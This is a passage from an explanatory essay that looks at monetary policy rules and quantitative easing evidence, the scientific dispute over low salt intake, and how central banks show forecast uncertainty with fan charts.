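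These results are encouraging for a committee whose members believe in different models, since each might accept a rule that none would have chosen. But the tests assumed that the central bank could observe the output gap, which section 4 gives good reason to doubt. A central bank also can't be sure it has the right list of models. Tetlow (2012), in *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States*, examined 46 successive versions of the Fed's main model and found important differences across them in the model's behaviour and the best settings for simple rules.

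### Svensson's objection and constrained discretion

Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist who later served on the Riksbank's board, objected that a formula with two or three inputs forces a central bank to ignore most of what it knows. If inflation rises by 1 point, a bank following the Taylor rule raises its policy rate by 1.5 points, whether the cause is a tax change that will drop out of the figures in a year or a lasting rise in wage growth. He preferred what he called a targeting rule, under which the central bank commits to a goal, states how it will trade inflation against output, and sets the policy rate so that its forecasts meet that standard.

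The model tests only partly support Svensson. Rules that used forecasts were at most 20% better than rules that used current data, and at most 5% better in three of the five models. However, the forecasts came from the models alone, whereas Svensson wanted central bankers to add their own judgement. A more serious problem is that a targeting rule also depends on a model. When Levin and Williams applied the best targeting rules for the forward-looking model to the backward-looking one, the simulated economy became unstable every time.

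In 1997, Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin described a middle position they called constrained discretion. The government or the central bank publicly sets the goal, and the central bank uses its judgement to reach it and must explain the results. In Britain, for example, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than 1 percentage point away from the 2% target. The Bank of England's staff run simulations with simple policy rules, but Dhami and colleagues reject any "mechanical link" between these simulations and the committee's decisions.

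Constrained discretion is a good answer to the argument from temptation, because a fixed inflation target leaves policymakers little room to act on a secret wish for lower unemployment. It answers Friedman less well, because a committee that sincerely pursues 2% inflation can still misread the economy for years, and can explain the mistake in its letters only once it is visible. But the model tests suggest that binding the committee to a formula would be risky, because the formula's success would depend on which models are right.

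### Rules as a published benchmark

The Fed publishes what several rules would prescribe but keeps its freedom to ignore them. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which went to Congress on 10 July, compares four:

- the Taylor rule, with unemployment in place of the output gap;
- an adjusted version that keeps rates low for longer after a period in which they could not fall any further;
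- a "balanced approach" that gives unemployment twice the weight;
- a "first-difference" rule, the one in section 4 that needs no estimate of r\* or the NAIRU.

For the first quarter of 2026, the rules gave rates a little above the Fed's range of 3.5–3.75%. The Federal Reserve considers it "undesirable, at present" to follow any single rule strictly. It points out that the rules respond to few variables and mostly need estimates of quantities that nobody can observe. It adds that, according to some research, the first-difference rule often makes employment and inflation more volatile.

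The comparison also uses actual inflation and unemployment, which would have been different if the Fed had been following one of the rules all along. *Monetary Policy Report* (Arias and Drautzburg, 2025), a Philadelphia Fed study, addresses this by running the rules inside a forecasting model, so its results depend on that model.

Publishing the prescriptions doesn't oblige the Fed to follow them. The rules prescribed tighter policy as inflation picked up after the pandemic, but the Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022 (see section 10). Bills that passed the House of Representatives in 2015 and 2017 would have required the Fed to choose a rule, compare it with the Taylor rule and justify any departure, with the Government Accountability Office checking its compliance. Neither became law.

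Such a law would still have left the Fed to decide which rule to use and what to put into it. Taylor's original formula set r\* at 2%, while the FOMC's middle estimate in December 2025 implied 1%, and that difference alone changes the prescribed rate by one percentage point. The *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) from Fed Agenda, a group that campaigns for monetary rules, gave prescriptions for late July ranging from 3.76% to 6.01%. All were above the Fed's actual rate, but the lowest would have justified leaving it almost unchanged, while the highest would have meant raising it by more than 2 percentage points.

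## Why did central banks buy bonds before they knew how it worked?

Every rule in section 5 produces a policy rate, and a policy rate can't go far below zero, because people would withdraw their money from banks and hold cash. The Fed cut its rate to 0–0.25% in December 2008, when the US was losing more than half a million jobs a month. Glenn Rudebusch's version of the Taylor rule, described in section 4, gave a rate of −5% for the Fed. The MPC cut its rate from 5% in early October 2008 to 0.5% in March 2009 and still saw a substantial risk that inflation would fall below target.

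The Fed and the Bank of England both turned to quantitative easing (QE), buying large amounts of bonds with newly created reserves, the money that commercial banks keep at the central bank. The Fed announced purchases of up to $600 billion of mortgage-related bonds in November 2008. In March 2009 it raised the limit to $1.75 trillion and added government bonds. In *Large-Scale Asset Purchases by the Federal Reserve*, Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues (2011) believed that no investor had ever accumulated so many securities so quickly. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee started with £75 billion in March 2009 and reached £200 billion by February 2010.

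Past experience was little help. The Bank of Japan had tried QE from 2001 to 2006. In the early 1960s the Fed had swapped short-term government bonds for long-term ones, and researchers found no reliable effect on interest rates. But the Fed's purchases were small, and the US Treasury soon more than offset them by issuing new long-term debt.

### How a purchase works

Suppose the Bank of England buys £100 million of gilts (British government bonds) from a pension fund.

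1. The Bank holds an auction and accepts the offers that are cheapest relative to market prices.
2. It pays by adding £100 million to the reserve account of the fund's commercial bank. It creates this money by changing the entry in the account.
3. The commercial bank adds £100 million to the fund's deposit. It now has a new asset, the reserves, and an equal new debt to the fund.
4. The fund has cash in place of a long-term investment. If it still wants a long-term return, it buys something similar, such as company bonds or shares.
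5. Whoever sold those now has the deposit and the same choice to make. The deposit passes from seller to seller, and prices rise until people are content with what they hold.

When a bond's price rises, its yield (the annual return to someone who buys it at that price) falls. Companies can then borrow more cheaply, and people who own shares and bonds are richer and may spend more.

The Bank pays its policy rate on the new reserves, so the public sector as a whole has replaced long-term, fixed-rate debt with overnight, variable-rate debt.

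### The argument that nothing should happen

Neil Wallace argued in 1981 that a central bank's bond purchases need not change any prices. Suppose a bond costs £100 and will be worth either £90 or £110 next year. If the central bank buys it, the former owner has a safe £100 instead. But the central bank passes its gain or loss to the government, which cuts or raises the former owner's taxes by £10. He still ends up with £90 or £110, so he has no reason to value the bond differently.

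Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford reached a similar conclusion in 2003 for an economy with a policy rate of zero. People normally want money to make payments, but at a zero rate they already hold as much as they need for that, and any more is just another safe asset. Joyce, Lasaosa and colleagues explain in *The Financial Market Impact of Quantitative Easing in the United Kingdom* (2011) that purchases in such models work only by changing expectations of future interest rates or inflation. A promise to keep rates low might therefore do more than buying bonds.

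The argument rests on several assumptions:

- the people who sell the bonds foresee the change in taxes and bear it themselves;
- investors care only about what a bond pays and when, so nobody has a special need for 20-year gilts;
- everyone can borrow and trade freely;
- the purchase doesn't change the government's spending or the central bank's future policy.

None of these assumptions is quite true, and free borrowing and trading was especially unrealistic in 2008. Ben Bernanke joked in January 2014, shortly before he left the Fed, that the problem with QE is that "it works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory". He was exaggerating slightly, since James Tobin had explained decades earlier how purchases could work if investors don't treat different assets as interchangeable. In 2008 central bankers had several explanations of how QE might work, but no good estimate of how large its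 effects would be.

### Scarcity, signals and seized markets

An investor who holds a ten-year bond risks a loss if interest rates rise, and usually wants extra return, called the term premium, for taking that risk. In Tobin's explanation, when the central bank buys long bonds, fewer are left for investors, who then bear less of this risk and accept a lower premium.

Buying bonds in a recession may also lower long-term yields by signaling to investors that the central bank will keep its policy rate low for years. The Fed didn't intend its first purchases as such a signal. It was trying to reassure investors that it could still raise rates when the time came.

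A third possibility is that a large, regular buyer revives trading in a frozen market, because dealers will buy a bond more readily if they know they can sell it on. American mortgage bonds normally yielded about 0.9 percentage points more than government bonds, but the gap had grown to nearly 1.5 points by November 2008. The effect of having a regular buyer should fade once trading recovers, whereas the effect of scarcity should last as long as the central bank holds the bonds.

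### What happened to yields

If investors learn in March that the Fed will buy bonds in June, they bid up the price in March. Researchers therefore measured how yields changed around each announcement and added up the changes, a method called an event study.

| | United States (Gagnon and colleagues) | Britain (Joyce and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases studied | $1.7 trillion, 12% of GDP | £200 billion, 14% of GDP |
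| Announcements | 8 | 6 |
| Window | from the previous day's close to the close that day | from the previous day's close to the close a day later |
| Fall in yields | 0.91 points (ten-year government bonds) | just under 1 point (average of 5- to 25-year gilts) |
| With other choices | 0.55 points, counting all FOMC statements and minutes | about 0.5 points, with one-day windows |

The British results are good evidence that scarcity affected yields. The Bank at first bought only gilts with between five and twenty-five years left to run, and yields fell more inside that range than just outside it. In Wallace's account, two bonds with almost the same payments should have almost the same yield, whichever one the central bank buys. The differences had shrunk by November 2009, after the Bank widened the range and began lending out its gilts.

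Joyce and colleagues also looked at contracts in which two parties exchange a fixed interest rate for the overnight rate. Neither party has to own a gilt, so the fixed rate should reflect expected policy rates more than any shortage of gilts. These fixed rates fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the signal was weak and that scarcity caused most of the fall in gilt yields.

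The effect of bond buying is harder to isolate in the American case, because the Fed also said in two of its announcements that the policy rate would stay very low for some time. Gagnon and colleagues estimated that the rate investors expected in a year's time fell by only 0.04 percentage points on each of those days and rose by at least as much the next day. That estimate comes from a model, though, since nobody can observe the term premium.

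### Did the effect last?

In *A Skeptical View of the Impact of the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2018), David Greenlaw, James Hamilton, Ethan Harris and Kenneth West argued that event studies exaggerate the cumulative effect of QE. Yields tended to fall when the Fed announced purchases and to rise while it was making them. Econlib commented that much of the dispute is over how much weight to give each movement. A promise of more stimulus may also lower yields by revealing that the central bank thinks the economy is weaker than investors believed, as Money and Banking's *Relying on the Fed's Balance Sheet* pointed out.

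The American figures show why the choice of days matters. More than half of the 0.91-point fall came on a single day, 18 March 2009. On a typical day the ten-year yield moved by about 0.08 points, so eight ordinary days would add up to a change of roughly 0.23 points in one direction or the other. A fall of 0.91 is far too big to be chance. But counting every FOMC statement and set of minutes gives 23 days, on which chance alone would produce a change of about 0.38, and a fall of 0.55 is not so remarkable. (This doesn't mean the true effect was smaller. Most of the added days brought little news about purchases, so they mainly add noise.)

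Over the whole period the ten-year yield rose by half a point, so it must have risen by about 1.4 points on days without one of the eight announcements. Gagnon and colleagues attribute the rise to the end of the panic, a better economic outlook and a much larger government deficit. The end of the panic is a plausible cause, since yields on riskier company bonds fell by about 4 points on the same days. The deficit explains less of the rise, under 0.3 points. Using data for 1985–2008, Gagnon and colleagues estimated that extra long-term government debt worth 1% of GDP raises the ten-year term premium by 0.044 points, and the 2009 deficit was about 6% of GDP larger than forecasters had expected in December 2008.

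Applied to the Fed's purchases, the same approach implies that QE lowered the term premium by 0.38 to 0.82 percentage points, according to a summary by the St. Louis Fed (2011). This estimate helps support the event study because it doesn't depend on choosing days, but it assumes that the relation from calmer years held in a crisis. The first programme probably lowered American long-term rates by about half a percentage point, but we can't tell how much of that remained a year later.

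Central banks wanted lower yields in order to raise spending. The Bank of England estimated in 2011 that its first £200 billion of bond purchases had raised output by 1.5–2% and inflation by 0.75–1.5 points. But a Bank for International Settlements study found a much smaller effect on yields, according to Investment Week's *Bank of England 'overestimated' QE impact on gilts*. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Large-Scale Asset Purchase Programmes*, Chen, Cúrdia and Ferrero simulated the Fed's second programme and found that it added less than a third of a point to GDP growth and hardly changed inflation.

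### Central bankers studying themselves

Most of this research comes from central banks. Three of the four people who wrote the American event study worked at the New York Fed, which made the purchases, and all four who wrote the British one worked at the Bank of England. Oreste Tristani of the European Central Bank found that central bank economists had written 19 of the 28 studies of QE that Greenlaw and his colleagues cited. Tristani (2018), in *Discussion of A skeptical view of the impact*, also questioned whether Greenlaw's team was free of vested interests. Two of its members worked for Morgan Stanley and Bank of America.

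*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) found that papers by central bankers reported larger effects of bond buying on output and inflation than papers by academics, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank researchers who found larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards, and a survey showed that central bank managers were closely involved in producing research.

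Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected to the use of ordinary regression, which a few extreme estimates can distort. (Martin Weale had himself voted on QE as a member of the MPC.) The objection is reasonable, because the gap is most visible among the largest estimates. Even if the gap is real, either group could be right, and central bankers may know more about how the purchases worked. But a reader who sees only a central bank's own estimates should probably expect the true effect to be somewhat smaller.

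### What the banks learned by doing it

Central banks learned quickly how to buy bonds. The New York Fed watched trading volumes and the gap between buying and selling prices, and varied its purchases of mortgage bonds between $2 billion and $9 billion a day to avoid disrupting the market. When its heavy buying of older bonds issued by the mortgage agencies began to distort the market, it started buying newer ones as well.

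Central banks learned much less about QE's effect on jobs and prices. They had no similar economy without QE to compare with, and none of the British announcements listed by Joyce and colleagues specified what result would count as failure. Repeated purchases also made the effect on yields harder to study. The Bank of England's *Using changes in auction maturity sectors* explains that investors learned to predict purchases from economic news, so announcements eventually contained little new information. The banks could have randomised the order in which they bought bonds of different maturities, which would have provided clean evidence about scarcity with almost no drawback, though no evidence about inflation.

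The first purchases were defensible despite the lack of evidence. Under the rule in section 1, a committee facing a possible depression could justify QE at modest odds of success, provided that a needless purchase would do little harm. Buying bonds seemed to carry little risk of harm because a central bank can sell them again. That condition became harder to meet as the purchases grew. By 2021 the Bank of England had committed itself to buying £895 billion of bonds. That July the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee reported in *Quantitative easing: a dangerous addiction?* that there was too little evidence about the wider effects of QE and no clear plan for reversing it. The committee also warned that many investors suspected the Bank of buying gilts to help finance the government.

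### Losses and unwinding

A central bank that owns a bond yielding 2% makes a profit while it pays 0.5% on reserves and a loss when it pays 5%. Selling the bond doesn't avoid the loss, because a ten-year bond bought for £100 at a yield of 2% is worth only about £80 if yields rise to 4.5%.

Central bank losses have since shown that Wallace was right about who bears the risk of QE. The Fed lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024, and it covers these losses by keeping future profits that would otherwise go to the US Treasury. In Britain, the Treasury, which had promised to cover any losses, received about £124 billion in profits by 2022 and has been paying money back since. Official estimates put the eventual net cost above £100 billion. These sums leave out any jobs or tax revenue that QE produced, so they don't show that it was a bad bargain.

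The Bank of England has been reducing its holdings since 2022, partly by selling gilts. *How has QT affected the gilt market?*, from mallowstreet, reports that the Bank judged the effect on markets small. In June 2022 the typical respondent to a Bank survey thought expectations of the reduction had added only 0.1 percentage points to ten-year yields. This is hard to reconcile with early estimates that the first £200 billion of purchases lowered yields by nearly 1 point. Scarcity may matter much more in a panic, when few traders can take the other side of a trade, or the early estimates may have been too high.

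The Fed's holdings grew from under $1 trillion before the crisis to about $9 trillion in 2022, then fell to about $6.7 trillion as the Fed let bonds mature without replacing all of them. Holdings can't easily go much lower, because banks now rely on large reserves and short-term interest rates jump when reserves run short, as they did in 2019. Between December 2025 and August 2026 the Fed bought about $200 billion of short-term government debt to keep reserves up, according to Richter (2026), in *Warsh Promised Regime Change at the Fed*. It still had $1.87 trillion of mortgage bonds in early December, which would take another ten years to run off at November's pace.

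### Kevin Warsh's review

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May 2026, has long argued that the Fed owns too many bonds. According to the Hindustan Times' *Fed chief Kevin Warsh flags new task forces*, he thinks its holdings distort market prices and draw it into decisions that belong to elected officials. Other Fed officials reply that markets are not distorted and that the current system controls short-term rates very well. Warsh has also suggested that a smaller portfolio would let the Fed cut its policy rate. David Wessel of the Brookings Institution told The Daily Upside's *Can Kevin Warsh Tame the Fed's $6.7 Trillion Balance Sheet?* that this would lower short-term rates and raise long-term ones, which could make mortgages more expensive.

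Warsh's two arguments are hard to combine because the more the Fed's bonds hold down long-term rates, the further the Fed could cut its policy rate after selling them, but the more the sale would hurt home buyers. By Gagnon and colleagues' estimate, selling $1 trillion of long-term bonds, about 3% of American GDP, would raise the ten-year term premium by only a little over 0.1 percentage points.

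One of the five task forces that Warsh set up in June is reviewing these holdings. The economists Karen Dynan, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein lead it, according to The MortgagePoint's *Fed Announces Leadership, Members of Five Task Forces* (2026). Warsh said in October that its recommendations would probably reach the FOMC early in 2027 and that he expected no material effect on current policy, Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) reported. Richter thinks nearly everyone on the committee would like to exchange some long-term bonds for short-term ones, while reducing the total is more contentious. If QE works through scarcity, that exchange would undo much of its effect without reducing reserves.

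## Should whole populations be told to eat less salt while experts dispute low intakes?

Nutrition researchers disagree about whether a large cut in salt would do good or harm, whereas economists in 2009 disagreed about how much good bond buying would do. One group of researchers thinks that people who eat less salt have less heart disease, down to very low intakes. Another thinks the relation is a J-curve, with the lowest risk at a middle level of intake and higher risk on either side.

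Salt is sodium chloride, and 2.5 grams of it contain about a gram of sodium. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the average adult consumes 4.31 grams of sodium a day and recommends less than 2 grams, which is 5 grams of salt. The Senate committee settled on the same 5 grams in December 1977. Guidelines in the United States, Canada and Britain set limits of 2.3 to 2.4 grams of sodium, and the American Heart Association suggests 1.5 grams as an ideal for most adults. Researchers who believe in the J-curve put the safest range at roughly 3 to 6 grams of sodium, and most people's intake is already in that range.

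Both groups accept that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure, at least in people whose pressure is high. Cook (2020), in *Sodium and health*, describes a pooled analysis of 47 trials that cut sodium by an average of about 1 gram a day. Systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, fell by 4 points in people with high blood pressure and by 1.3 points in others. Most researchers also agree that very high intakes are harmful, but they disagree about intakes below about 3 grams a day. Yun, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, consider it justified to reduce excessive intake but leave open whether ever lower targets bring proportional benefits.

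The blood pressure trials can't settle the dispute over low intakes because sodium has other effects. When intake falls below about 2 grams a day, the body releases hormones to retain sodium, and blood fats rise. Nobody knows whether these changes cause enough heart disease to outweigh the benefit of lower blood pressure.

### How the PURE study found a J-curve

The best-known evidence for the J-curve comes from the Prospective Urban Rural Epidemiology (PURE) study. O'Donnell, Mente and colleagues (2014), in *Urinary Sodium and Potassium Excretion, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Events*, analysed 101,945 of its participants in 17 countries. More than 90% of the sodium people eat leaves in their urine, so a full day's urine gives a good measure of intake. The PURE researchers instead took one sample from each person, in the morning before breakfast, and estimated the day's total with a method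 called the Kawasaki formula:

1. Measure the sodium and the creatinine in the sample. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that people excrete at a fairly steady daily rate.
2. Predict the person's daily creatinine from sex, age, height and weight. For a man, the prediction in milligrams is 15.12 × weight (kg) + 7.39 × height (cm) − 12.63 × age − 79.9.
3. Multiply the sample's ratio of sodium to creatinine by that prediction.
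4. Take the square root and multiply by a constant.

Over an average of 3.7 years, 3,317 participants died or had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure.

| Estimated sodium (grams a day) | Participants | Died or had a major event | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 10,810 | 4.3% | 1.27 (1.12–1.44) |
| 3–3.99 | 21,131 | 3.1% | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) |
| 4–5.99 | 46,663 | 3.1% | 1 (comparison group) |
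| 6–6.99 | 12,324 | 3.2% | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |
| 7 or more | 11,017 | 3.3% | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) |

The odds ratios allow for age, sex, smoking and several other differences. When the researchers also allowed for blood pressure and diet, the excess risk at the highest intakes fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, which fits the idea that salt does harm by raising blood pressure. The excess risk at the lowest intakes remained, at 19%.

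### What repeated collections found

The Trials of Hypertension Prevention recruited Americans with slightly raised blood pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s and taught a randomly chosen group to eat less sodium. Researchers measured sodium intake from 24-hour urine samples, usually three to seven per person. Over the following decade or so, people assigned to eat less sodium had about 25% less cardiovascular disease, according to Cook, who worked on the follow-up.

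The researchers also followed 2,275 participants who had not been in the sodium-reduction groups. Their risk rose roughly linearly, by about 17% for each extra gram of sodium. Those who ate less than 2.3 grams had a 32% lower risk than those who ate 3.6 to 4.8 grams. But only one participant in ten ate that little, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 66% lower to 37% higher, so the Trials alone can't rule out the 27% higher risk found in PURE.

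Ma and Hu (2021) combined these participants with people from four other American and Dutch studies, all of whom had given at least two full-day urine collections. Among 10,709 people, 571 had a heart attack, a stroke or an operation to reopen blocked arteries. Each extra gram of daily sodium was associated with an 18% higher risk (95% confidence interval 8% to 29%), and the relationship was linear from about 2 to 6 grams. When the researchers used only one day's urine for each person, the figure fell to 10%, because one day is a poor guide to what somebody usually eats.

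Sodium had almost no relation to deaths from all causes in this analysis. Ma and Hu suspect that deaths unrelated to heart disease hid the effect, which is plausible because only 22% of the deaths were cardiovascular. Still, these data do not prove that people who eat less salt live longer.

PURE had almost ten times as many participants, which reduces random error but doesn't help if the formula places certain kinds of people in the wrong group.

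### How a straight line can look like a J

A small number of frail people in the low-sodium group can distort the comparison. Suppose that 3% of healthy people on a low-sodium diet have a heart attack or stroke within a few years, compared with 3.3% on a moderate-sodium diet and 3.9% on a high-sodium one. If 100 frail people, whose risk is 10% whatever they eat, join 900 healthy people in the low-sodium group, that group's rate becomes 37 in 1,000, or 3.7%. Low intakes then look more dangerous than moderate ones, even though more sodium means more risk for healthy people at every level.

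The Kawasaki formula could put people in the wrong sodium group. If two men, both 170 cm tall, gave identical urine samples, the formula would estimate 16% less sodium for a 75-year-old who weighs 60 kg than for a 50-year-old who weighs 70 kg, because the older man's predicted creatinine is lower. If that prediction is too low, he could be put in a low-sodium group partly because of his age and weight, which also affect his risk of dying.

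He, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Errors in estimating usual sodium intake by the Kawasaki formula*, tested the formula on people from the Trials of Hypertension Prevention, whose intake they knew from repeated urine collections. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Briefs*, a J-curve appeared in the relation between sodium and mortality when sodium intake was estimated with the formula. Graudal (2019), in *Errors in application of the Kawasaki formula to estimate sodium intake*, replied that they had misapplied it. They had used full-day urine in a formula designed for a morning sample. Cook also counts this as a limitation.

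Naser, He and colleagues (2021), in *Spot Urine Formulas to Estimate 24-Hour Urinary Sodium Excretion*, partly answer Graudal. They used data from 10,034 visits to people in Bangladesh and looked at blood pressure instead of deaths. Blood pressure rose steadily with measured sodium, but followed a J-shaped curve when sodium was estimated with the Kawasaki formula or either of two others. They too mostly applied the formulas to full-day urine, but one of their three groups also had morning samples, and there the Kawasaki formula gave similarly shaped curves with both kinds of sample.

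PURE's own blood pressure readings are harder to explain this way. Average systolic pressure rose with each sodium group, from 127.9 mmHg in the lowest to 137.7 in the highest. If the formula had distorted PURE's data as it distorted the Bangladeshi data, blood pressure should have followed a J too. This comparison is rough because the PURE figures are raw averages, but it suggests that the formula may not account for all of the J in PURE, even though it can produce a false one.

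Frail people may also actually eat less sodium, because they have lost their appetite or a doctor has told them to cut down. Researchers call this reverse causation, since the illness affects the diet. In PURE, 7.5% of the lowest sodium group took diuretics, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart failure, versus 4.5% of the comparison group.

O'Donnell and colleagues have a good reply. They repeated the analysis without smokers, people with diabetes, cancer or heart disease, and people taking heart medicines. The excess risk in the lowest-intake group rose from 27% to 62%, when it should have shrunk if known illness explained the J-curve. Leaving out everyone who had an event in the first two years gave an excess risk of 34%. These checks can't remove the effects of undiagnosed illness or a generally poor diet, and O'Donnell and colleagues accept that reverse causation may explain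 part of the result.

On balance, the straight line has better support between about 2 and 6 grams, because the studies behind it measured intake far more accurately. But the same few researchers produced much of this evidence. Norm Campbell, a Canadian doctor who campaigns for lower sodium, co-wrote the analyses by He, Naser and Ma and their colleagues. Too few participants in any of these studies consumed less than 2 grams to show much about that range.

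### A moderate cut and a large one

Suppose a government could lower average intake from 4.31 grams to 3.3, or go on to WHO's limit of 2. The table sets today's risk at 100 and applies the 18% per gram from the repeated collections and the odds ratios from PURE. (It assumes that sodium causes the differences in risk and ignores the fact that the two studies counted slightly different events.)

| Average sodium | Risk if the line is straight | Risk if PURE's J-curve is right |
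|---|---|---|
| 4.31 grams | 100 | 100 |
| 3.3 grams | 85 | 101 |
| 2 grams | 68 | 127 |

The cut to 3.3 grams lowers risk by 15 points under the straight line and raises it by 1 under the J-curve. By the rule in section 1, it is worth making if the straight line has more than about a 6% chance of being right. Going from 3.3 grams to 2 lowers risk by another 17 points under the straight line but raises it by 26 under the J-curve, so the straight line would need more than about a 60% chance of being right. A government could make the first cut while its advisers still disagreed about the J-curve, but it could hardly justify the second without siding with the straight line.

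This calculation assumes everyone eats the average amount, which makes the first cut look easier to justify than it is. In Ma and Hu's data, intakes have a standard deviation of about 1 gram. If everyone ate about a gram less, the share of people below 3 grams would rise from 10% to 38%. On PURE's figures, average risk would then rise by about 7%, and the straight line would need about a one-in-three chance of being right to justify the cut. The evidence above supports at least that chance. In practice, reducing salt in processed food would lower intake less for people who eat little of it, so fewer of them would fall below 3 grams.

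The same adjustment isn't much use for the second cut. PURE has a single odds ratio for everyone below 3 grams, a group whose estimated intake averaged 2.4 grams, so it has little data at the level WHO recommends.

A government could advise only people with high blood pressure to eat less salt, to avoid pushing people who already eat little salt to even lower intakes. Supporters of advice for everyone answer that blood pressure rises with age and that eating less salt early in life might prevent the rise. Ahrens and Hegsted had much the same argument about cholesterol in 1977.

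Estimates of lives saved don't help to choose between the curves, because they assume that the J-curve is wrong. *Sodium and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2014), for example, attributes 1.65 million deaths in 2010 to sodium intakes above 2 grams a day. O'Donnell and colleagues point out that projections of this kind start from blood pressure trials and assume that blood pressure rises linearly with sodium intake, and disease risk linearly with blood pressure.

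### Replacing some of the salt

Potassium lowers blood pressure, and some table salts contain potassium chloride in place of some of the sodium chloride. The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study tested such a salt in 600 Chinese villages, with about 21,000 people who had had a stroke or were older and had high blood pressure. Researchers gave participants in a randomly chosen half of the villages a mixture of 75% sodium chloride and 25% potassium chloride, while the other participants kept using ordinary salt. Over nearly five years, people given the substitute had 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths.

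Supporters of either curve can accept this result. The substitute lowered sodium intake by only about a third of a gram, from a level well above 3 grams, so hardly anyone moved into the disputed range. It also raised potassium intake, which was linked to lower risk in both PURE and Ma and Hu's study. In PURE, people with the highest estimated potassium intake had 22% lower odds of death or a major event than those with the lowest.

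For the same reason, the trial can't show whether 2 grams of sodium is safe, or how much of the benefit came from potassium. The participants were also at unusually high risk. Ma and Hu note that nearly 60% of the deaths were cardiovascular, so a healthier population would probably see a smaller effect on total deaths. The trial excluded people with serious kidney disease because they may be unable to get rid of extra potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. The trial detected no increase in such harm, but a country that put potassium salt in every shop would have to protect people with serious kidney disease.

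Chinese villagers also add most of their salt in their own kitchens, so buying a different salt can change their diet. In Britain most salt comes in processed food, so the change has to come from manufacturers.

### Britain's reformulation programme

From the mid-2000s the British government asked food companies to gradually remove salt and set voluntary targets for bread, breakfast cereals, ready meals and other products. Shoppers didn't have to change their habits, which matters because, according to *No U‐turn on sodium reduction*, people find it hard to keep to a low-sodium diet for more than six months unless the food supply changes too.

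Average salt intake in Britain fell from about 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011, or from 3.8 grams of sodium to 3.2, close to the 3.3 grams of the moderate cut above. Feng He and Graham MacGregor, who have long campaigned for less salt, argued in 2014 that the programme had contributed substantially to England's better health. Between 2003 and 2011, average systolic pressure in England fell by 3 points and deaths from stroke fell by about 40%.

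The programme probably lowered blood pressure, but it can't explain most of that improvement. Based on the trials, cutting sodium by 0.6 grams should lower systolic pressure by about 1 or 2 points. And a 3-point fall would prevent far fewer than 40% of stroke deaths. Cook lists other changes that may have influenced the trends in Britain and in Finland, which also cut its salt intake. These include less smoking, wider use of statins and better medical care. The programme had no control group, so the size of its effect remains a matter of judgement.

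### How each side cites itself

A health minister who asked for a summary of the research might get a different answer depending on who wrote it. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know*, collected 269 reports on salt and health from 1978 to 2014, two-thirds of them comments, letters or narrative reviews. They classed 54% as supporting population-wide salt reduction, 33% as contradicting it and 13% as inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when both reached the same conclusion. Few people on opposite sides had written anything together.

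Systematic reviews are supposed to prevent this kind of selection by using inclusion rules set in advance. But if one of the ten reviews on salt included a given study, there was only a 27% chance that another did too, and for randomised trials the chance was 15%. The reviews covered somewhat different questions, which explains part of the mismatch, but supportive reviews included 44% of the supportive studies, while other reviews included only 23%.

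Citing your own side isn't always bias, since a researcher who thinks single urine samples give false results has a reason to leave out studies that rely on them. In a reply, Neal (2016), who led the salt substitute trial, argues that the evidence strongly favours cutting salt and questions the reasoning of people who doubt it. Neal also chaired the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group.

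The argument had changed little by 2026, when the *European Journal of Preventive Cardiology* published a Viewpoint by Stolarz-Skrzypek, Asayama and Staessen on the ideal intake of sodium and potassium. In a letter that May, Campbell, Guichon and Cappuccio (2026), in *Dietary sodium reduction*, accused them of citing evidence selectively. They objected that the Viewpoint relied on studies with single or limited urine samples and ignored both the repeated collections and the long-term follow-up of randomised trials. By their account, cutting sodium from about 3.6 to 2.7 grams in those trials had reduced cardiovascular disease by about 26%. (A different pooled analysis that Cook describes puts the reduction at 18%.)

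Campbell and colleagues are right that repeated collections deserve more weight. But Campbell is an author of every work in their reference list except the Viewpoint. One is a policy statement that urges researchers not to conduct, fund or publish studies that use single urine samples to link sodium with disease. Such studies have serious faults, but if journals followed that advice, it would be harder to check whether the J-curve comes entirely from the formula.

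A long trial of low intakes would be better evidence than any of these studies. Cook reports that researchers with differing views have tried to agree on a design and suggested prisons, where a kitchen can change everyone's salt intake at once. The researchers would have to follow prisoners for years, many of them after release, and justify experimenting on people who can't easily choose what they eat.

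## How do institutions tell the public how unsure they are?

The World Health Organization's limit on sodium gives no sign that researchers disagree about low intakes. Central banks publish far more about their doubts, mostly through fan charts, dot plots of individual officials' views, and scenarios, which are forecasts of what would happen under stated assumptions.

### Fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as bands of colour that widen into the future. In the Bank of England's version, the darkest band surrounds the central projection and should contain the outcome 30 times out of 100. Each of the two lighter pairs of bands should contain it another 30 times. The Bank expects the outcome to fall outside the fan the other 10 times.

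The Bank's staff set the width of the bands by measuring how wrong earlier forecasts were at each horizon. For the July 2026 charts, they used errors from 2004 to mid-2025, excluding the pandemic. Suppose the central projection is 2.6% and past errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve, the bands run from 2.0% to 3.2%, from 1.3% to 3.9% and from 0.1% to 5.1%.

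The width of the fan depends heavily on which years the staff count. Given the Bank's typical errors from section 3, a fan for inflation a year ahead would extend about 1 percentage point either side of the central projection if they counted only 2015–19, and 7.6 points if they counted only 2021–23. A fan based only on 2015–19 would have made the inflation of 2022 look practically impossible.

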